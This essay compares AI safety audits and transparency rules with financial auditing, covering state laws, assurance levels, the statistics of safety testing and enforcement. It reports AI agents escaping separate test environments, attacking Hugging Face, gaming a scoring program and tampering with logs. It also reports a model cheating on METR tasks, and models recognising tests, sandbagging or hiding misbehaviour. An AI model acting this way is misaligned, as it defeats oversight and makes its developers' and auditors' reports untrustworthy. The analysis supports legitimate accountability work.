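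The Illinois audit is also narrow. It covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, but not the section on reporting critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if it had failed to report a critical safety incident, unless that failure also broke the developer's framework. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they can make compliance easier by promising less.

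The developer then publishes a summary and a copy of the auditor's report, which it may redact on the same grounds as its other public documents. A listed company cannot redact its auditor's opinion. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to see some of them.

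### Inspectors and lawsuits

In December 2001, the energy company Enron went bankrupt after using partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so a partner who challenged the accounts risked losing more than the audit fee. American accounting firms reviewed one another's work at the time, and within weeks of the bankruptcy Andersen passed a review by another large firm, Deloitte.

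Congress replaced this system in 2002, after an even larger fraud came to light at WorldCom, also an Andersen client. The new PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors choose audits to review, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board publishes reports on what they find, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

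Nobody inspects AI auditors in this way. Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency may investigate complaints about a registered auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general. SB 813 requires the same agency to develop procedures for suspending a designated organisation. Both measures depend largely on someone noticing and reporting a bad audit, which is difficult when most of the evidence is confidential. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations, and Virginia has ordered officials to study the idea.

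Investors can also claim damages from a financial auditor if the audited accounts in a prospectus are materially wrong, unless the auditor proves that it made a reasonable investigation. In a prospectus like Anthropic's, this liability covers the audited accounts but not the 93 pages of risk factors.

Illinois's AI safety act penalizes developers rather than auditors. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A careless auditor might still face a claim for breach of contract or negligence, but the act gives victims of an AI accident no special right to sue the auditor.

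California considered using liability to encourage audits. If a state-approved organisation had certified a developer's model, an earlier version of SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive. This protects victims from lax certification but gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

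### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for an AI auditing profession, proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. Auditors would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The plan does not cover gradual loss of skills, which Chakravorti wanted Anthropic to report.

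Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company rather than one model. An auditor might correctly conclude that a public chatbot is safe while the company's staff use a more dangerous version with fewer restrictions. A thief could also copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without the chatbot's safeguards. Enron's auditor faced a similar problem because the company's most important debts were in partnerships outside its accounts.

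AI systems also change faster than a set of accounts. The figure for a company's bank balance on 31 December will still be correct in June. But if an auditor tests a model in March and the developer loosens a safety filter in April, the March result may no longer describe the system people are using. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. They would occasionally examine slow-changing matters, such as management, in depth, use automated monitoring, and carry out new reviews after a major release or incident.

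The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its answers. Gray-box access includes some of the system's internal parts, and white-box access lets auditors examine its inner workings.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; the ability to turn some safety filters off; written statements from the company and some internal information | Yes, after early pilots |
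| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; the ability to remove all safeguards; internal safety documents and staff interviews | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | White-box access, more monitoring and the authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet |
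| AAL-4, very high | Continuously | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management, sufficient to detect active deception | Not yet |

At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and review the documents the company gave them. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests to check whether it had run them as described. They would look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and check whether the model they were examining was the one customers used.

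Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the lower two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. This is a large gap, since financial auditors have to plan for both. The AI audits feasible today rely more than financial audits do on the company telling the truth. An audit at AAL-4, the highest level, would go further than a financial audit, because it would aim to rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

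The Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale. The auditor will see unredacted documents about the whole company, a level of access that resembles parts of AAL-2. But the act does not require the auditor to test any models, which even an AAL-1 auditor would do.

The proposal goes further than the state laws on independence. It calls for disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and might win business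 under such a scheme. That is a reason to examine their case for audits carefully, though strict independence rules would also restrict their employers.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments found a way to share an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and they published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

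Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. The three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

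Each investigator would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages a day to finish them all in six days. They did much of the reading with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing TIME, reports that this used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A version of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them about it. Greenblatt himself called the work a "slop-vestigation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

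The $400,000 in credits would probably not break the financial rules on its own, even though it looks like the obvious conflict of interest. Companies pay for their own audits, and nothing in TNW's account suggests that the credits depended on a favourable result. Illinois and California would also allow payment on those terms. The sum is small for a large developer. Illinois requires an audit above $500 million in revenue, and $400,000 is 0.08% of that.

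Using OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI's model is harder to defend. When financial auditors rely on information a company has produced, they must gather evidence that it is accurate and complete. The equivalent here would be to have people read a random sample of the messages and compare their conclusions with the model's. If they checked 300 of the 70,000 messages and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the model had misread fewer than 1%. Up to 700 messages could still have been misread, and a deceptive model could mislead investigators by misreporting only the few that mattered. A competitor's model would at least not have been involved in the incident.

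Control is where the investigation would fall furthest short of the financial standard. A financial auditor decides what to examine, and the client cannot edit the auditor's opinion. OpenAI, by contrast, decided whether to admit the investigators and could redact what they published. Greenblatt also says that OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, but the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, which suggests that the investigators were not confined to that week. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can give that statement some weight, since the investigators published findings that embarrassed the company.

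METR also depends on developers for access to the models it tests, so it has a reason not to offend them. Financial auditors can lose clients too, but a listed company that dismisses its auditor must hire another and publicly disclose the change, including any recent disagreements with the auditor over its accounts. OpenAI, by contrast, had no duty to invite an investigator.

The six-day investigation was an emergency response to one incident, and nobody presented it as a full audit. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators in a fuller inquiry should establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause, for instance by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and check whether the developer's remedy would address it. METR says this could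 take weeks or months.

### When financial audits fail

Financial audits also have serious weaknesses. PCAOB inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An opinion may also be correct even without enough evidence behind it. Still, these failure rates are high for a profession that has had more than two decades of inspections.

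An audit opinion is therefore not proof that a company's accounts are accurate. But even if financial audits are poor, they differ from AI audits because their quality can be checked. The 39% figure exists because auditors had to keep their working papers and inspectors could reopen them. Nobody will be able to calculate a similar rate for Illinois' first audits, since the act does not require anyone to inspect them and developers may stop auditors from keeping copies.

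The failures are a stronger argument against introducing audits and inspection in the same order as finance did. American law required independent audits of prospectuses in 1933 but created no public inspector of those audits until 2002. Illinois is about to repeat this by requiring audits before anyone has the job of inspecting them. A state that lacks the staff for a full inspectorate could start more cheaply by requiring auditors to keep complete working papers on the developer's premises and giving officials a right to read them there.

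There is also evidence that the quality of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year trial, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Repeating a six-day investigation of 1,200 AI agents would also be much harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions.

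Illinois already has part of what it would need to try something similar. As Levi and colleagues explain, the state may charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. If legislators extended that charge to cover audits, the state could choose the auditors and developers would still pay for them.

TNW reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts began advising the EU under the AI Act on 1 June 2026. If the panel warns that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the European Commission can investigate. The Commission selects the panel's members, so a developer cannot replace an expert whose conclusions it dislikes. But officials may choose badly if they understand the technology less well than the companies do. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise and move too slowly.

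## Checking a financial figure and checking a risk claim

Even the most independent auditor can confirm a claim only with evidence that settles it. An auditor can check a company's bank balance with the bank, but there may be no practical way to gather enough evidence to confirm a developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Confirming a bank balance

Suppose a company reports $50 million in cash on 31 December. Under double-entry bookkeeping, it records every transaction in at least two accounts. When a customer pays a $2 million invoice, the company adds $2 million to its cash and subtracts $2 million from what customers owe it. An executive who invents $2 million of cash must also invent a matching entry, such as a sale or a loan, and the auditor can look for the customer or the lender.

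The auditor also confirms the company's cash balance with its bank. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the American standard on confirmations, the auditor sends the request to the bank and receives the reply directly, so the company cannot alter either. The auditor can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, or look up the balance in the bank's system. If a reply comes from an unfamiliar address or doesn't identify the sender, the auditor must consider whether someone intercepted it. The Federal Register (2023) lists the duty to confirm cash as a new requirement, although many auditors already confirmed it. The requirement applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

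Later events can also confirm a figure or expose an error. If a company says on 31 December that a customer owes it $2 million, and the customer pays in January, the payment is good evidence that the debt was real. The PCAOB lets auditors use later receipts as evidence when customers don't reply to requests to confirm what they owe. Invented cash also tends to be discovered, because the company cannot pay its bills with it.

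No bank or other outsider has a record of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and neither does the developer. Waiting to see whether one happens helps very little. The chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the true risk is 0.1% a year, and still 99% if the true risk is 1%, so a year without one gives almost no reason to prefer either estimate.

### The rule of three

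The most direct way to estimate how often a model fails is to test it many times and count the failures. Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record was (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

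p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have had only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million clean ones. A single failure among those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and testers would then need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to one in a million.

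Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of refusing every prompt. At a rate of one in 100, the chance would be only 0.5%, so refusing every prompt is strong evidence that failures are not that common. Safety tests of this size are therefore useful for detecting frequent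 failures but nearly useless for detecting very rare ones.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group are slightly correlated, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. Matching three million independent trials would then require about ten million prompts.

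Developers don't always publish enough to make the calculation. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, since they receive individual responses. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, examined nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials.

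Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail about 1,000 times a day. Most of those failures would be harmless, so estimating the risk of a catastrophe from a failure rate also requires estimating how much damage each failure might do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that carry out long series of tasks. Testing for the catastrophe itself would take far too long, because researchers would need to observe about 3,000 years of independent, catastrophe-free use to show that the chance is below 0.1% a year.

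Regulators who rely on such bounds must also accept that some will be wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, acknowledges that a certified system may still fail more often than its certificate allows. Its method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more conservative formula that works for a wider range of measurements. Under that formula, supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take about 1.5 trillion clean trials, so a developer might have to abandon a safe model because it couldn't prove the model was safe.

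### Ways to manage with fewer trials

A developer might try to avoid running millions of trials by using several safeguards and testing each one separately. Suppose a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past the model's refusal, a filter on its answers and a monitor of the user's account. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. It would then seem enough to run 900 trials, 300 for each safeguard.

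The safeguards may not fail independently. A request written in code might confuse the model, the filter and the monitor for the same reason. If every request that defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, the combined failure rate is 1%, rather than the one in a million expected if failures were independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a mathematical result showing that, without any assumption about how the failures are related, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

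Researchers can also extrapolate from small tests. A model may refuse a request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of compliance for each request and found that the highest probability in a set grew in a regular way as the set became larger, so they could fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

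This is progress, because Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples instead of assuming the trend would continue. But a factor of ten is a wide margin when the claim concerns a catastrophe. They also tested Claude models that are now old, and they assumed that real requests would come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers would not adapt.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that bounds the chance that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop once it is low enough, without making the result less reliable. In its simplest form, the method requires them to draw every input independently from the same source.

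These calculations apply only to the kind of request that testers use. Kaur compared two public test collections with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Real attackers may write prompts that are more like the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests. Three million trials without a failure put no limit on how often an attack will succeed if it uses a technique that testers never tried.

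### One model with three scores

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

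| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. There are reasonable arguments for different ways to score cheating. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task properly, but it might be able to. The ability to cheat may also help a model get around its developer's controls.

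Daimler-Benz's accountants could explain item by item why German and American rules gave different results, but METR would have to run more tests to find out what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without cheating. METR still judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Even a sensible judgement about risk may therefore rest on little direct measurement.

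### Models that recognise tests

An auditor's check doesn't change a bank balance, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether 746 transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

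A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted, or act on it. Li and colleagues did not measure either behaviour, but they cite evidence of both. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one. Researchers have also changed models' behaviour in safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

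*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested. A clean record is also harder to interpret, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass three million trials and still fail often in use. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected this and told METR. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

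### Abilities that testers fail to find

A model may also have an ability that testers don't know how to bring out. Li and colleagues found this while measuring how well models recognise tests. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Using the same questions for every model understated some models' ability by as much as eight percentage points, so the researchers chose the best questions for each model separately.

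To check a test for dangerous abilities, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which testers try their method on a model they already know has the ability. Suppose a method draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to one-ninth of what they were. If the rate for acceptable models were 85% instead, finding nothing would reduce the odds by only a third. When a developer reports only the rate for dangerous models, readers therefore can't tell how much a negative result lowers the odds of danger.

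Kaur says developers routinely build suitable comparison models but almost never publish how well their tests work on those models. A hospital laboratory would have the same problem if it reported a negative result from a test that nobody had tried on a sick patient.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to check the problems before it published the set in 2024. A model writes a solution without seeing the tests that decide whether it is correct. Developers commonly reported their models' scores, and progress on such tasks also matters for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

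OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole set, and there may be more among the problems they did not examine. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, which made models look less capable than they were. The auditors also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the problems or answers from memory, which made them look more capable than they were.

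OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision found that 27.4% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate team of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. By the lower estimate, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the set. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, which may partly explain how the models passed them.

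These audits are encouraging in that engineers could open each problem and see what was wrong with it. Outsiders cannot do this with a secret test for biological weapons, even if there are good reasons for the secrecy. The audits also took much expert time, and programming is one of the easier skills to test automatically.

### Results that soon go out of date

Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure what someone can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

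Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their chances of success.

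The trial is better evidence about real laboratory work than a written biology test, on which leading models already outperformed experts. But such evidence takes a lot of work to produce. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By then, developers had released newer models. The trial's results don't show whether those models help novices more, and repeating the trial for every release could take longer than the time between releases.

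### Financial estimates that nobody can confirm

Financial reports also contain claims about things nobody can observe directly, and investors rely on these claims every day. A bank's annual report, for example, contains many estimates, and lawmakers have kept annual reports despite them. Someone could defend AI safety reports on the same grounds.

One example is the value of an asset that nobody trades. US GAAP calls a valuation "Level 3" if it depends on important assumptions that nobody can observe in a market. For a stake in a private company, the required return is one such assumption, and raising it from 10% to 12.5% can cut the value by a fifth, as in the earlier share-price example. A listed company with such assets must disclose the important assumptions, including their range and average, and explain how the assets' total value changed during the year. If it later sells the stake,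 readers can compare the price with the earlier valuation.

Banks must also estimate how much borrowers will fail to repay. Suppose a bank has lent $10,000 to each of 100,000 people and expects 2% of them to repay nothing, so it sets aside $20 million. If 3,000 people default instead of 2,000, the bank loses $30 million, and readers can see that it set aside too little. With so many loans, 1,000 extra defaults are far too many to be ordinary bad luck. But loans can default together in a recession, which is one reason many banks had too little in reserve in 2008.

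Oil companies cannot know exactly how much oil they will recover from a field. The SEC lets them count reserves as "proved" only if geological and engineering data make recovery reasonably certain. A company that estimates reserves using probabilities must have at least a 90% chance of recovering the amount it reports. The SEC also prescribes how to calculate the oil price, and companies must disclose revisions to earlier estimates each year. These rules don't prevent every mistake. In January 2004, Shell removed 3.9 billion barrels, about a fifth of its proved reserves, from that category.

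Companies' forecasts receive more protection. Under a 1995 law, investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over an incorrect forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the result. The protection doesn't cover financial statements or initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the forecasts in its prospectus. Investors can compare most forecasts with the company's results within a year or two.

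Auditors examine asset values and loan losses but usually not oil reserves or forecasts. They can test the company's assumptions, make their own estimate, or look at what happened after the end of the year. They must also review the previous year's important estimates for signs that managers were consistently too optimistic or pessimistic.

The accountant is therefore right that a useful reporting system can include claims nobody can confirm at the time. Developers could adopt two of finance's methods immediately. They could state their assumptions, such as which attackers they considered and how the test requests differed from real ones. They could also give ranges, as METR and Hong and colleagues did, and show how the result would change under another scoring rule.

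It is harder to compare estimates with later outcomes for AI catastrophes, which developers hope never to see, than for loans, where a bank can learn from thousands of defaults. Developers could instead make predictions about more common events. For example, a developer might forecast how many ways around its safeguards outside researchers would find in three months, or how often its monitors would catch a model cheating during internal use. If it made 20 predictions and gave each a 90% chance of coming true, about 18 should come true. If only 12 did, readers would have good reason to distrust its confidence in other matters.

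A good record on such predictions would still be limited evidence about catastrophes. A developer might predict ordinary failures accurately but overlook a rare cause of disaster that never appeared in its tests. Similarly, a bank's loan-loss estimates can work well until the first severe recession. But the bank can use records from past recessions, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

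### Ranking claims by how easily anyone can check them

The claims in a single transparency report can range from ones as easy to check as a bank balance to ones that nobody knows how to confirm. The table below starts with the easiest to check.

| Claim in a safety report | Best available check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test on this model on 3 March" | Dated logs and records of computing use | Someone may have altered the records or left out other tests |
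| "The model failed 4 of 328 prompts" | Rescore the saved responses or repeat the test | The scoring rule may be poor, or the test may contain mistakes |
| "It fails fewer than 1% of requests like these" | At least 300 independent trials without a failure | Real requests may differ from the test requests |
| "The model cannot help a novice make a known weapon" | Skilled testers, a positive control and trials with people | Better prompts, tools or training may reveal the ability |
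| "It behaves in use as it did in our tests" | Monitoring of real use, compared with test results | The model may recognise tests or avoid detection |
| "The remaining risk of catastrophe is low" | Experts' review of the whole argument and its assumptions | The experts may have overlooked a cause, and no feasible number of trials can settle the question |

The order is approximate because a developer that lost its logs might find the second claim easier to support than the first. Claims lower in the table generally depend on those above them. For example, a developer that cannot show when it ran a test has little basis for saying what its model can't do.

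Readers and lawmakers could expect different things from a developer for different rows. For the first two, a developer can give exact figures and keep the evidence. For the middle rows, it can report the number of independent trials, an upper bound on the failure rate and the results of any positive control. It can't supply three million realistic trials to support the last claim, but it can name in advance the results that would make it withdraw that claim. If testers later find one of those results, anyone can check whether the developer withdrew the claim.

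## Enforcement against false or missing reports

An AI developer may name in advance the test result that would make it withdraw a safety claim, then fail to disclose that result when it occurs. The SEC, criminal prosecutors and shareholders can all take legal action against listed companies that hide bad news, and employees can earn money by exposing them. American AI safety laws leave enforcement almost entirely to each state's elected attorney general.

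### What the SEC and prosecutors do

The SEC publishes the questions its staff send companies about their filings, along with the companies' replies. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 doesn't make any agency responsible for routinely reading developers' frameworks and transparency reports.

If the SEC's enforcement division suspects a violation, it can demand documents and testimony and then sue. It can ask for a civil penalty, disgorgement (giving up the profits of the violation) and an order barring someone from running a listed company. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud as a crime. Bernard Ebbers, who ran WorldCom, received a 25-year prison sentence in 2005. The state AI laws provide only for civil penalties.

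The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the year to 30 September 2026. According to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026), 235 of these were new cases, 66 were against companies that had failed to file their reports, and 47 sought to suspend or bar people after a conviction or court order.

| Year to 30 September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 456 | 348 |
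| New cases | 303 | 235 |
| Money the SEC won in orders | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion as adjusted) | $1.095 billion |
| Money returned to investors | $262 million | $731 million |

The $17.9 billion total for 2025 is misleading because $14.9 billion of it came from one judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, as Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) explains. The adjusted figure excludes both that judgment and amounts the SEC treated as already paid elsewhere.

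Even after the adjustment, enforcement fell sharply. A Reuters review in *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (The Straits Times, 2026) found that the SEC had brought the fewest actions since 1991. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins says the number of cases is not the best measure of success and that the agency should concentrate on ordinary fraud. Senator Elizabeth Warren has promised that Congress will examine whether the agency still protects the public.

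Only a small part of this work concerns what listed companies report. Cases about company reporting, audits and accounting made up 10% of the 2025 total, or about 46, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In 2026, fewer than 7% of new cases, or at most 16, were against listed companies or their subsidiaries, according to research cited in Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

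### How a fall in price creates plaintiffs

Shareholders can also sue under Rule 10b-5. They must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of material fact, that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares, and that it caused them a loss. Reliance was once a serious obstacle because most investors never read company filings. No court could try the claims of 50,000 investors together if each had to show what they had read, and few investors would sue alone over a few thousand dollars.

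The Supreme Court largely removed this obstacle in *Basic v. Levinson*, the case about the company that denied its merger talks. It reasoned that the price in an efficient market reflects all public information, including false information, so anyone who trades at that price indirectly relies on the false statement. Courts can presume this reliance if the statement was public and material, the market was efficient, and the investor traded after the statement but before the truth came out.

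Two of the six justices who decided the case rejected the presumption. Justice Byron White objected that the court was turning a new economic theory into law, and that many investors trade because they think the price is wrong. In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), the court kept the presumption but let companies defeat it early in a lawsuit by showing that the false statement had not affected the price.

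Suppose a developer falsely reports that its model passed a safety test that large customers require. Its shares trade at $100, but would trade at $90 if investors knew the truth. Investors buy 40 million shares at $100. When a newspaper reveals the failed test, the price drops to $85, on a day when similar companies' shares fall by 5%. About $5 of the $15 drop would have happened anyway, so the false statement cost these investors $10 a share, or $400 million. A court can use trading records to identify who bought during the period, and the fall in price to measure what they lost.

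Most shareholder lawsuits over false disclosures settle if they survive the early stages, usually for much less than the estimated loss. The company or its insurer pays, so current shareholders partly compensate earlier ones. But lawyers who earn a share of the settlement have a reason to look for false statements that officials have missed.

A false safety report that has not yet harmed anyone creates no comparable group of plaintiffs. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. If a developer falsely claims to have tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, everyone may be slightly less safe, but nobody can point to a loss or show that they are worse off than anyone else.

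Shareholders of a listed developer might sue instead, but only if investors care enough about the risk to move the share price. In the earlier invented example, a missing safeguard cost the shareholders of a $1.1 trillion developer an expected $0.55 billion a year. At a required return of 10%, that would reduce the company's value by $5.5 billion, or 0.5%. By the same calculation, the cost to society would be $50 billion. Share prices often move by more than 0.5% in a day for no obvious reason, so plaintiffs would struggle to show that a false claim about the safeguard had affected the price.

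OpenAI isn't listed, so its shares have no public market price. Each investor would therefore have to show that they relied on the false statement. Buyers in a public offering have an easier claim over a false prospectus, because they generally don't have to prove reliance or intent. But they can recover only the amount by which the shares fell below the offer price.

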